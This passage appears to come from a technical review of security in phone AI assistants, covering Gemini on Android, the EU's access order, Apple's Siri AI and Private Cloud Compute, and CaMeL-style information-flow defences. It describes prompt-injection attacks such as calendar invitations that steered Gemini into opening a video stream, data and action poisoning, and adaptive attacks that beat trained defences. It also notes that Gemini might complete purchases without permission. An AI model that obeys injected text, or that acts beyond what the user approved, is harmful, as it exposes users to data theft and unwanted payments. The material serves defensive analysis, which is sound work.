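A developer could make the booking function refuse any call the user has not confirmed. With screen automation, confirmation depends more on how Gemini behaves. Computer Control lets an assistant hand the app back to the user before a payment, but Google describes no rule in Android that requires the assistant to do so.

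Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* says that Gemini may pause for the user to complete a transaction, and aims to request confirmation before it messages a driver or changes an address. It also warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and that an app could contain hostile text meant to make it do so. Google tells users that monitoring tasks is their most important protection and holds them responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. This is a lot to ask, since the feature works in the background so that users can do something else.

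Functions are therefore safer than screen automation for bookings and payments, and Gemini uses a connected app when one is available. But an attacker can still influence what Gemini sends to a function. If a user asks for a ride to the restaurant in a friend's email, Gemini might take the address from an attacker's email instead, and the booking function would still receive a valid destination. Neither Android nor the ride company can tell that the address came from a stranger unless Gemini passes on its source. Information-flow control is meant to keep track of where data came from.

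Screen automation can work with a ride app, for example, even if its developer hasn't added support for AppFunctions. This wider coverage is probably why Google released screen automation to the public first.

### Calendar invitations that steered Gemini

Google already had evidence that outside text could misdirect Gemini. *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025) tested the Gemini website, the mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant with hostile text in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. It demonstrated 14 attack scenarios, with effects that included spam, phishing, false information, data theft and control of devices in the victim's home.

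*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) traces one of these attacks from a calendar invitation to a video stream of the victim. The invitation might take effect when the user asked Gemini about their calendar. If it did, Gemini opened a video meeting. The attacker had no access to the camera, but Gemini could open an app that had it, so the assistant again acted as a confused deputy.

The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. The ratings combine judgements about how practical an attack is and how much harm it could do, so they don't mean that 73% of attempts would succeed. The ease of the attacks is more worrying, because the researchers needed no special hardware or knowledge of Gemini's internal workings, only the ability to send the victim an email or an invitation.

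The researchers reported the attacks to Google before publication, and Google added protections. In mid-2025 Google described several layers of defence, including training Gemini to resist attacks, filtering hostile content, removing suspicious links and requiring confirmation for some actions. The researchers then reassessed the threats and lowered their ratings to between very low and medium.

That repair stopped the attacks the researchers had found but did not fix the underlying weakness. In 2026 other researchers showed that attackers could use notifications to take over Gemini on Android, as described earlier. Gemini can also now operate shopping and ride apps, which it could not do in 2025. Google compares the new safeguards for Android to those in its Chrome browser. According to 9to5Google's *Google explains Gemini in Chrome’s agentic browsing security, protections*, the Chrome safeguards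 combine fixed rules with defences that work only some of the time.

### The European Commission's order

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a European Union law that sets obligations for the largest digital platforms. Article 6(7) requires Google to give other companies free and effective access to the same Android features its own services use. Google may take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the integrity of the system.

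The European Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to decide what the European access rules mean for AI assistants. It published draft measures on 27 April and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. According to *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers eleven features. Rival assistants will be able to call functions in apps, including Google's own apps such as Gmail, Calendar and Messages. They will also be able to automate screens through Computer Control, change system settings and search data that apps store on the phone. The Commission says apps can already use Google's on-device models, but the decision guarantees that rivals get the same performance from them as Google's own services do.

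Google has until the release of Android 18, or 1 August 2027 at the latest, to comply. It has an extra year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The April draft set most deadlines for 1 January 2027.

Google may require certification for the five most sensitive features: screen automation, app functions, system settings, central access to app data, and suggestions based on what the user is doing. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, accept applications from 1 May, and make sure each assessment takes no more than four weeks. Independent organisations will also be able to certify assistants.

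Google appealed to the EU's General Court in September, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so the deadlines still apply unless the court intervenes. At the end of November, Google still let only authorised system assistants use other apps' functions, according to its documentation.

### Security and competition

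Google objected that the April draft could "compromise user privacy, security, and innovation," according to The Next Web's *The EU is about to tell Google that Gemini cannot have Android*. After the July decision, Google warned that giving outside apps deep system permissions would bypass hardware protections and risk a security catastrophe, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*. Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

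Apple supported some of these concerns. Its response to the draft (Apple, 2026) listed accidental audio recording, access to personal data, and actions in apps among the risks. Apple has an interest in the outcome because the Commission could impose similar requirements on the iPhone.

The Commission's main reason is competition. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android phones, and Gemini can do things on those phones that other assistants cannot. The Commission answers the security objection by pointing to user consent, existing European privacy and security laws, and certification.

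In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), the economist Fiona Scott Morton notes that most people use one phone, so an AI company can reach them properly only if the phone's operating system gives it access. A rival may have a better model and still lose because it cannot see the screen or act in apps. She compares this to Google's payments to make its search engine the default, and argues that regulators should act before users and data concentrate around one assistant. Google's app list gives a small example of how access affects competition. In India, Gemini can use the delivery apps Zomato and Blinkit but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto.

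Google is right that every additional assistant with these permissions adds risk. An assistant that can read Gmail, browse the web and send messages meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, and a careless or dishonest company could build one. But assistants from trusted manufacturers are vulnerable to prompt injection too. The calendar attacks worked on Google's own assistant, so Android also needs protection from Gemini when an attacker misdirects it.

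Critics of the final decision think it leaves Google too much control. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that the five restricted features are nearly the same as those rivals need most. Google can set the certification criteria, approve the outside certifiers and temporarily suspend an assistant that it believes is causing serious harm. One possible criterion, that an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", is hard to measure. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission held that a platform owner should not have discretion over who benefits from the access rules.

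It is reasonable for Google to have the power to suspend assistants, since an attack could spread faster than a regulator can respond. Letting Google set the standard its competitors must meet is harder to defend. The Commission could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring Google to publish the attack tests and apply them to Gemini on the same terms.

### An interface for assistants that Google does not control

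Google could design Computer Control assuming that the assistant would cooperate. Android provides the permission dialog, the virtual display and the limits on each session, while Gemini decides when to pause, what to refuse and when a purchase needs confirmation. Another company's assistant would make those decisions differently, and a malicious one could skip them. Any protection Google wants to guarantee therefore has to be built into Android or the app being operated.

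Under the equal access rule, Google may not give rivals unnecessarily cumbersome settings or extra steps for the user, so it can't rely on warnings that appear only for other companies' assistants. If payments need a system confirmation, Gemini should have to go through it as well. That would also protect users when hostile text misdirects Gemini.

Developers could make payments and messages easier to check by marking the buttons that send them, or by offering those actions only as functions, with a confirmation before each one. Either approach would require extra work from app developers, which screen automation was meant to avoid.

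Android will also have to isolate assistants from one another. It now allows only one screen session at a time, which prevents two assistants from operating the same app at once, but rivals will need fair access to that session. An assistant should not be able to read another's screenshots or use its permissions, and it should treat notes and messages written by another as untrusted input. Each assistant that copies the user's mail and calendar to its own servers creates another place from which the data could leak.

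Certification can show that a company tested its assistant and has a process for fixing flaws. It is weaker evidence of how the assistant will behave months later, because the company can replace the model on its servers without changing the app on the phone. Android should therefore still enforce the limits on a certified assistant.

Google had prepared AppFunctions for calls from more than one assistant. *Add machine_learning/allowlisted_app_functions_agents to WritableFlags* (Liao, 2025) added a setting to Android's code in August 2025 that lists the agents allowed to execute functions. The list controls which assistants may make calls, but not whether a call matches what the user wanted. Adding stronger checks now would be a fairly small retrofit, since AppFunctions is still in preview with Gemini and Computer Control serves only preinstalled assistants. It will become harder once many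 companies have built assistants that depend on the current interfaces.

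## Siri AI: declared app actions on the device and attested servers in the cloud

Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and released it that September as a beta with iOS 27 and its other new operating systems. According to Apple (2026), the assistant can search a user's messages, mail and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and carry out tasks in apps. To act in an app, Siri calls actions that the developer has declared, much as Gemini does with AppFunctions. If a request is too demanding for the device, Siri sends it to servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff could not see the data.

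Checks on the device limit what Siri can do after a stranger's text has misled it, while the server design limits what Apple, its suppliers or an intruder can learn from a request. Apple has not offered Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, where access rules like those imposed on Google could require Apple to give rival assistants access.

### How Siri finds an action

An App Intent is an action that a developer describes to the operating system, including the inputs it needs and their types. An intent for deleting photos, for example, accepts a list of photos, so the model can't give it a web address or a sum of money. As with AppFunctions, this restricts the form of the input but not its source.

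A component called the system orchestrator connects Siri to the App Toolbox, which holds the available actions, and to the Spotlight index, which the iPhone already used for search. Apple says both work entirely on the device. Turning on Siri AI merges it with Spotlight, according to *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. After that, people who pull down on the screen to look for an app or a contact also invoke Siri.

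Apple has written standard definitions, called schemas, for common actions such as deleting photos or setting a timer. When a developer's intent adopts a schema, the intent becomes a tool that Siri's model can choose.

### Deleting a photo

Apple's developer session *Secure your app* (2026) gives an example of such an intent in Loose Leaf, a fictional social network for tea drinkers. When a user asks Siri to delete a blurry picture from a tea party, the model selects the app's DeletePhotoIntent and specifies which photo to delete. The operating system then passes the intent to a risk evaluation component before the app's code runs.

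This component combines fixed metadata attached to the schema with the current state of the system. The metadata, which developers get automatically when they adopt the schema, marks deleting photos as destructive. If the combined risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm. If the user declines, the system doesn't call the intent, so the photo isn't deleted.

The intent also has an authentication policy, which determines whether it can run while the device is locked. Siri works from the lock screen, so without this policy somebody who picked up a locked phone could ask Siri to delete pictures or read out private data. Each schema has a default policy. Developers can make it stricter, but if they try to weaken it, they get an error when they build the app. For an intent without a schema, the developer can set the policy directly.

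Both checks run in the operating system, outside the model, so an attacker cannot bypass them simply by injecting an instruction to skip them. Google has not described an equivalent system dialog for AppFunctions. Apple could also add the risk metadata centrally, without waiting for developers to rate their own actions.

### Poisoned details and poisoned actions

In the session, Apple defines indirect prompt injection as instructions embedded in extra context "with the intent to redirect control flow." This context can be part of the initial prompt or the result of a tool call. In one example, a user asks Loose Leaf's assistant to organise a tea party, and a calendar event contains an instruction to delete sensitive data. Anyone can send a calendar invitation, as researchers showed when they attacked Gemini in 2025.

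Apple distinguishes two effects of a successful injection:

- **Data poisoning** changes the details of an action. The user asks to send a message to their mother, and the attacker makes the model send it to the attacker instead.
- **Action poisoning** changes which action the model takes. The user asks for a summary of an email, and the model opens a malicious web page with the email's contents added to the address.

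If the user requested only a summary, a system could in principle refuse every action except reading and summarising. That rule would stop the action poisoning in Apple's example but not the data poisoning, where the user did want to send a message. The changed recipient would be caught only if the system knew where the address came from or the user noticed the change.

Apple also broadens one condition of Willison's lethal trifecta from communicating externally to taking any action with side effects, so that the trifecta covers more than data theft.

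Even creating a timer can be risky, because the schema includes an optional text label that the model writes. An attacker could get the model to store an instruction there. When the user later asks for a list of timers, the label enters the model's input again, and the attack continues in a conversation unrelated to the original email. Apple says this is why the risk evaluation considers the current state of the system as well as the type of action. A rule based only on the type of action would either tire users by asking them to confirm every timer or leave this route open.

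### Fixed rules before probable ones

Apple tells developers to start with deterministic controls, such as confirmation requests and checks for whether the device is locked, which behave the same way however the model has been manipulated. Apple recommends them because developers can audit them and reason about their guarantees.

Spotlighting, which is unrelated to the Spotlight search index, is a probabilistic control. The developer puts markers around untrusted text so that the model treats it as information and not as an instruction. Apple recommends the method but warns that an attacker can write an injection to counteract the markers. Redaction, in which software removes personal details before text reaches the model, is more dependable because the model cannot leak details it never received. However, the software may fail to recognise some of them.

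Siri AI uses a combination of these methods. An Apple security engineer named confirmation prompts and spotlighting as examples in a question-and-answer session transcribed in WWDC Index's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026). Apple had reason not to depend on the model alone. An article published by the RSA Conference describes a test on software before iOS 26.4 in which researchers overcame the defences of Apple's on-device model with an average success rate of 76% over 100 prompts.

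### What developers have to decide

Siri's built-in checks cover intents that an app offers to Siri. Developers who build their own agents with Apple's Foundation Models framework have to supply more of the protection themselves. Apple asks them to list every source of text that an outsider could have written, then every action and the harm it might do. In Loose Leaf, the calendar and the feed of friends' posts are untrusted, ordering tea costs money, and posting to the public feed could leak data.

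The framework lets developers add their own checks. The onToolCall callback runs after the model requests a tool and before the tool executes, and if the callback raises an error, the tool does not run. A developer can therefore put the confirmation for tea orders in this callback, and it will cover every order the agent makes. The developer still has to write the confirmation dialog and list the tools that need it. If they later add a payment tool and forget to list it, the payment goes through without confirmation.

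Another callback, historyTransform, lets a developer mark or redact text before each run of the model. The changes last for only that run, so unless the developer stores them, the software has to reapply them on each pass through the agent's loop. Someone who tested only the first step might not notice that the protection was gone by the second.

At least one developer wanted more than this. In a forum thread titled *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, the developer asked whether an intent could declare its own level of risk, whether Siri kept an audit trail that apps could show to users, and what happened when a multi-step task failed partway. An Apple engineer replied that the session was about a different framework and suggested another forum. A separate answer, *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, confirmed that developers can configure confirmations and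 authentication in certain situations, but did not address audit trails or failed tasks. Li and colleagues found the same gap in coding agents, which could not undo a task that failed halfway.

Multi-step tasks will soon be more common. On 3 November, Apple gave all developers a preview of deeper Siri integration in the iOS 27.3 beta. Developers can combine several actions into an "app skill", which Siri performs in response to a single request (Antipov, 2026, *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать*). Siri can also infer which app the user means from the open window or the conversation. Developers can test these features internally now, but the App Store will not accept apps that use them until spring 2027 (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*).

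This delay gives Apple time to change the rules before many apps depend on them. Asking the user to approve an app skill's whole sequence at once is convenient, but the user would be approving later steps before Siri has read the text that might corrupt them. Asking for approval at each step is safer but removes much of the benefit of combining the steps.

### Will people read the confirmations?

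A confirmation protects the user only if they notice when something is wrong. If a person sees ten confirmations a day and one in a thousand comes from an attack, they would see a malicious one about every hundred days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones. By then, many people would probably be tapping "yes" without reading. Pirch and colleagues gave a similar warning about agents that often ask for approval.

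Apple's risk-based approach is a sensible answer to this. Asking the user less often makes each request more noticeable, and the system can save its requests for destructive actions or for when the model has been reading untrusted text. However, the risk evaluation becomes part of the trusted computing base. If it wrongly rates an action as safe, the user gets no chance to refuse. Apple's session describes the dynamic part of the evaluation only in general terms, so developers cannot predict exactly when Siri will ask.

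Confirmations also work better against action poisoning than against data poisoning. A user who asked for a summary has good reason to be suspicious of a request to delete their photos, but one who asked to send a message expects to confirm it and may overlook an unfamiliar address or a changed account number. The dialog needs to show these details clearly, and would help more if it also showed that the address came from an email. Enforced data labels could supply that information, but Apple has not said that Siri keeps them.

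Apple seems to accept that consent has limits. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reported in November that the Apple executive John Ternus wanted Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but only once the company was sure that users truly understood the risks. That condition is hard to meet because the engineers who build these systems still regard prompt injection as unsolved.

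### An app that could answer for the user

A deterministic check can still contain a programming error. During the beta of macOS 27, the developer and security researcher Guilherme Rambo found that an app could impersonate the user to Siri. Ben (2026) explains in *„Hey Siri, wer hat Ja gesagt?“*, on the German site ifun.de, that a faulty permission check let the app fake both a request and the user's confirmation of it.

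Rambo showed that a malicious app could use the flaw to obtain private photos and the user's location, and to unlock a door connected to Apple Home. The app did not need its own permission for the photo library because it could use Siri's. This is another confused deputy attack. It required no prompt injection, and a better model would not have prevented it, because the model was carrying out what appeared to be a genuine request.

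Rambo reported the flaw on 31 July, and Apple fixed it before the public release. Apple's security notes for macOS 27 list it as CVE-2026-43736. It is unclear from Rambo's account whether the attack would also have worked on an iPhone. The repair was easy because Apple had to correct only one check and no released apps relied on the old behaviour. If each app had drawn its own confirmation dialog, Apple would have had to get many developers to correct their code.

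After the release, Apple's notes for the iOS 27.3 beta warned of another problem. Siri may sometimes show an app's data without asking the user to unlock the device, even if the developer has required it. According to Antipov, the problem affects the test version and there are no confirmed attacks. Still, it is a failure of the control Apple recommends for protecting against someone holding a locked phone.

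Apple's September updates fixed 273 recorded flaws across all its operating systems. Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) linked this to the growing use of AI to find vulnerabilities. Most such flaws have no particular connection to Siri, but a flaw in the operating system Siri runs on can undermine Siri's checks.

### Private Cloud Compute and its five requirements

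Larger requests go to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 for its earlier AI features. Apple protects iMessage with end-to-end encryption, so it can't read the messages it carries. Requests to a language model in the cloud can't be protected this way, because the server needs the unencrypted request to answer it. In an ordinary cloud service, an administrator repairing a fault could copy that request, or a network component could record it by accident. A company may promise not to keep the data, but outsiders usually can't check.

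*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's technical introduction to the system, sets five requirements. The table gives the methods used on the original servers, which contain Apple's own chips.

| Requirement | Meaning | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none afterwards | The software deletes the data after replying; each restart makes anything left in storage unreadable |
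| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, without relying on outside components | The server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it; load balancers, which distribute the requests, have no keys to read them |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff cannot get around the protections, even during an emergency | Apple left out remote shells and debugging tools; only specified logs and measurements can leave |
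| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot pick out one person's data without attacking the whole system | Requests carry no user identity, and only a small group of servers can read each one |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and check that live servers are running it | Apple publishes the software and a permanent log; devices refuse servers that do not match the log |

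Apple prefers removing a dangerous function to forbidding its use. A summary of a 2025 conference talk published by AI Engineer (2025) illustrates this with SSH, a common tool for controlling a server remotely. Removing SSH from a server prevents an administrator who breaks the rules, or a criminal with an administrator's password, from using it to get in, whereas telling administrators not to use it leaves it available.

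Willison (2024) was most impressed by the enforceable guarantees and verifiable transparency because they address future changes to the software as well as the version that experts first examined.

### A request from the phone to its deletion

Attestation shows that the server receiving a user's data, such as a long email to summarize, is running software that researchers can inspect. A security chip in the server signs a cryptographic hash of each piece of software the server has loaded. A hash is a short value calculated from the software, and it changes if anybody alters the code.

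1. The device decides whether its own model can do the work. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined this process in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, a study of the system before its expansion to Google's data centres. They found that summarising an email on request used PCC, while automatic previews in Mail stayed on the device. The user did not learn which had happened and could not choose to use only local models.
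2. The device attaches a one-time token to show that it may use the service. Apple issues these tokens with blind signatures, a method of signing something without seeing it. The service can later recognise a valid token without knowing whose device received it.
3. A load balancer suggests a small group of available servers. It has no information that identifies the user, so it cannot direct a chosen person to a compromised machine.
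4. Each server supplies its attestation. The device checks the certificate for the server's hardware and compares the software hashes with Apple's public log. If they don't match a published release, the device sends that server nothing.
5. The device encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can open it. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which knows the device's internet address but cannot read the contents. The relay hides the address from Apple.
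6. One of the servers decrypts the email, runs the model and returns the summary.
7. The server deletes the request. It regularly clears the memory areas that handled user data, and it creates new storage keys whenever it restarts, so old data on the drive becomes unreadable.

The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but cannot remove one without detection. Apple could still write a version of the software that copied users' data, but devices would accept it only if Apple put that version's hash in the log, where researchers could find it.

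Researchers may have to wait for that evidence, because Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if related updates became available. The hash of a harmful version would be public from the start, but outsiders might not be able to examine the code until it had been running for weeks. At their 2026 session, Apple's engineers said this checking happens "in real time", which is true of the comparison each device makes but not necessarily of an expert's review.

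### The move to Google Cloud

For its first two years, PCC ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, for work including complex reasoning and tool use by agents. Apple had built its new models with technology behind Google's Gemini models. It described the server design in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* and said that all five requirements were unchanged.

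| | Apple's servers | Servers in Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Main hardware | Apple chips, including the Secure Enclave security chip | Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors, Google's Titan security chips |
| Protection of data in use | A restricted operating system that runs only approved code | Isolated virtual machines, with further protections for the software around them |
| Basis of attestation | Keys tied to Apple's Secure Enclave | At least two independent vendors' roots of trust for components that could leak data |
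| Protection against altered hardware | High-resolution imaging, tamper switches and an outside observer | A permanent public record of all the hardware in the service |
| Approval of software | Apple | Apple |

According to Google Cloud, Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's Confidential Computing isolate virtual machines in hardware and keep their data encrypted. This is meant to protect a customer's work from the company that owns the computer, a stronger form of the separation that Recall's enclave provides on a PC. Apple did not consider this isolation enough on its own, because an attacker who controls the surrounding system may be able to infer secrets from side channels such as timing or memory use.

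Apple therefore counts everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application as part of the trusted computing base. That base is larger than before. Apple used to design the main chip and the operating system together, but the guarantee now also depends on products from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. A serious flaw in any of them could expose data while the server is processing it.

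Requiring attestations from two vendors reduces one of these risks. An attacker who stole the keys that one manufacturer uses to vouch for its hardware would still have to defeat the other manufacturer's check to pass off altered software as genuine. But attestation establishes only which software is running, so both attestations would still be correct if the genuine software had a bug or a chip leaked data through a side channel.

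Apple added other barriers inside the servers. A separate process handles incoming network data, and an isolated virtual machine holds the keys. According to WWDC Index's transcript, Apple also processes images on separate machines because image formats are complicated and an attacker could hide harmful data in an image. This adds a small delay, which the engineers accepted.

Not all of these protections were ready at the start, and Apple said in June that the Google Cloud service would move gradually towards the full set during the summer preview. But Apple had settled the basic rules two years earlier, before it had an assistant with such broad access, so it could require its suppliers to meet an existing standard. Microsoft, by contrast, designed Recall's enclave after researchers had exposed weaknesses in the first version.

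### What outsiders can check

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers researchers a security guide, rewards for reporting flaws, and a Virtual Research Environment that runs the server software on a Mac. For the Google Cloud version, Apple promised to publish all the software, provide research tools, and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. It also promised an updated security guide later in 2026.

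The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's assertion about its controls on how it prepares servers for PCC, in a report that Apple (2025) released. The report covers the year to July 2025, so it does not cover the machines in Google's data centres.

In the most detailed independent test of the device side, Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the published protocol and found no sign that one request influenced the answer to another. The second finding is consistent with servers deleting request data but does not prove it, because a server could keep the data without using it in later answers.

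The researchers also found differences between what Apple published and how the live service behaved. They used the same "one-time" token two to five times before it stopped working. The service accepted tokens taken from another Mac, although Apple's documentation said it would check that a device's tokens belonged together. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code, so a reviewer who only read the code would have wrongly concluded that the servers performed it.

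None of these flaws let the researchers read anyone else's requests or use the service without a valid token. Another finding bears more directly on the privacy promise, because each one-time token comes with a value that can link it to the device's longer-lasting token. A server with both could be used to identify which requests came from the same device. Apple limits this risk by giving the data needed to make this link only to the server that handles the request, which would have to be compromised or run different software to misuse it.

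Dittmar and colleagues object that researchers cannot rebuild PCC's software from its source code and compare the result with Apple's version. Apple publishes only some of the code, so experts have to reverse-engineer the finished program, which is slow and makes mistakes more likely. Apple could reduce this problem without changing the servers by publishing the rest of the source code and instructions for producing an identical build.

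Trail of Bits, a security firm, pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that Apple's promise to keep no data holds only if it never trains models on PCC requests, because a trained model retains information from its training data even after the original requests are deleted. Apple says it uses the data only to fulfil the request, and researchers can check the published software for evidence to the contrary.

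Apple discloses less about where the servers are. InfoQ reported in July 2026 that Apple was still running its own servers alongside Google's but had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it was using. In a developer forum thread titled *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, one developer asked how users could find out where PCC processed a request, and whether a business could restrict its data to one region. The thread shows no reply. Strong encryption makes location less important for secrecy, but some companies have legal duties that depend on where their data goes.

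PCC's protections also do not apply when an app uses another company's model, according to an Apple engineer. Apple's framework lets developers send requests to providers such as Anthropic and Google, but developers have to read those companies' terms and explain them to users.

### Hostile text on a trustworthy server

Suppose the email in the earlier walk-through contains a hidden instruction to send the email's author a private document. The phone checks the server's attestation and confirms that the server is running the right software. The phone encrypts the email, the server decrypts it, and the model follows the instruction by sending the phone a request to find and send the document. The server then deletes the user's request as promised.

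PCC has worked correctly at every step. The attestation covers the software and the model, and neither has changed. The attacker never needed access to the server, because the user's own device sent the text. Encryption kept Apple and Google from reading the email, but the model still received the injection in it.

Whether the document leaves the phone now depends on the device's checks. Siri may ask the user to confirm, and a careful user may refuse. If the hidden text only makes the model write a false summary, Siri may not ask, because showing a summary is not a risky action. The user could then act on the false information, for example by calling a fraudulent phone number.

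Deletion also makes an attack harder to investigate. A conventional provider that discovered a malicious email could search its stored requests for other victims and study how the model had responded. If PCC works as described, Apple cannot do this and has to rely on reports from users and researchers, and on any evidence left on the devices. A local record of Siri's actions could help without giving Apple the contents, and Google has promised Android users a limited one. Like Recall's history, the record would need protection.

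## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions: CaMeL and information-flow control

A stranger's text may already have influenced the model's choice of action by the time Siri asks the user to confirm it. Some researchers try to intervene earlier, either by training models to ignore instructions from strangers or by designing agents in which the model that plans actions never reads strangers' text.

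The redesigned agents use information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, carries the labels through each computation, and checks them before the agent acts. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of the idea in 1976.

### Teaching a model to rank its instructions

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that it follows the user's request and ignores a conflicting instruction in a web page. They can instead change the model's input, either by spotlighting, as Apple recommends, or by sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that developers can often add such methods to existing agents, but that they generally rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

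Early tests made these defences look better than they were, because researchers often reused fixed collections of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including marking and training. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In the original tests, attack success rates had been near zero for most of the 12.

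Harder tasks can have a similar effect. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack. The rate was 9.0% on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks.

The newest models do much better than this in the Gray Swan test described earlier, but that test reused attacks known to work across many models rather than searching for attacks against one particular defence.

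Such tests cannot rule out a new attack, so some researchers design the agent as if the model will eventually obey an attacker. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) welcomed CaMeL as an important advance and quoted a description in which it treats language models as "fundamentally untrusted components."

### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

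Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1. When the privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2. It receives only the two names, so an instruction in the email never enters its input.

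The controller can safely pass on an answer from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "newsletter", because an attacker cannot fit a new instruction into it. The controller has to replace free text with a name that stands for it. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake in the controller could also let hostile text through.

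Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, pointed out another weakness of separating the models. The separation protects the plan but does not prevent what Apple calls data poisoning. If the quarantined model has to find an email address in a document, hostile text in that document can make it return the attacker's address.

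### Sending Bob a document

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds labels to the data. In the paper's main example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

The privileged model, which acts as the planner, sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, a language that most models write well. A simplified version looks like this:

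```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
title    = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(address, document)
```

The planner finishes the program before any software opens the notes. An interpreter then runs it line by line and records which earlier values each value came from. If the notes contain an instruction to delete the user's calendar, the quarantined model may produce output that follows it, but that model has no tools, and the program has no line that deletes anything. The attacker can at most change the title or the address.

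The labels deal with those two values. CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, although in operating systems the word usually means an unforgeable token that permits one specific action on one specific resource. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL's labels record where a value came from and who may read it. When a program combines values x and y into a new value z, two rules apply:

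- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), so only people who may read both sources may read the result.
- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.

Suppose the user is Ana. Ana, Bob and Chen can all read and edit the notes, but only Ana and Bob may read the document. These permissions give the following labels.

| Value | Origin | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes | A file that three people can edit | No | Ana, Bob, Chen |
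| title | The notes, through the quarantined model | No | Ana, Bob, Chen |
| address | The notes, through the quarantined model | No | Ana, Bob, Chen |
| document | Ana's files, selected by the title | No | {Ana, Bob} ∩ {Ana, Bob, Chen} = {Ana, Bob} |

Before the last line runs, the interpreter calls a policy, a small piece of code that allows or refuses the action. A sensible policy for email requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of what the assistant is sending. If the address belongs to Bob, the check is {Bob} ⊆ {Ana, Bob}, which is true, so the interpreter sends the document. If Chen has altered the notes so that the address belongs to an outsider called Mallory, the check is {Mallory} ⊆ {Ana, Bob}, which is false, so the interpreter refuses or asks Ana.

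A stricter policy that required a trusted address would also stop the email to Mallory, but Ana would have to approve even Bob's real address, because it came from the notes. *Flowsh* (2026), a design for a command shell that tracks information flow, describes a useful compromise. It allows an email if the recipients are permitted readers or if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision to send it. Ana could then send the document to a lawyer outside the usual group by typing the address herself, but text in the notes could not cause the document to be sent outside the group.

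CaMeL can also improve privacy. The planner has to be a capable model, so it will often run in the cloud, but it receives only the request. A smaller quarantined model could run on Ana's device and read the notes there. The company that runs the planner would learn that Ana wants to send Bob a document, but not what the notes or the document contain.

### Planning one step at a time

CaMeL's planner has to write its whole program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design whose planner chooses one action at a time. It can read trusted results as they arrive and adjust its next action.

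FIDES gives the whole conversation a label. When a tool returns data whose label is more restrictive than the conversation's, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, and policies can block actions such as sending money. If the planner does not need to see the text, it can give the variable to a quarantined model and keep the conversation trusted.

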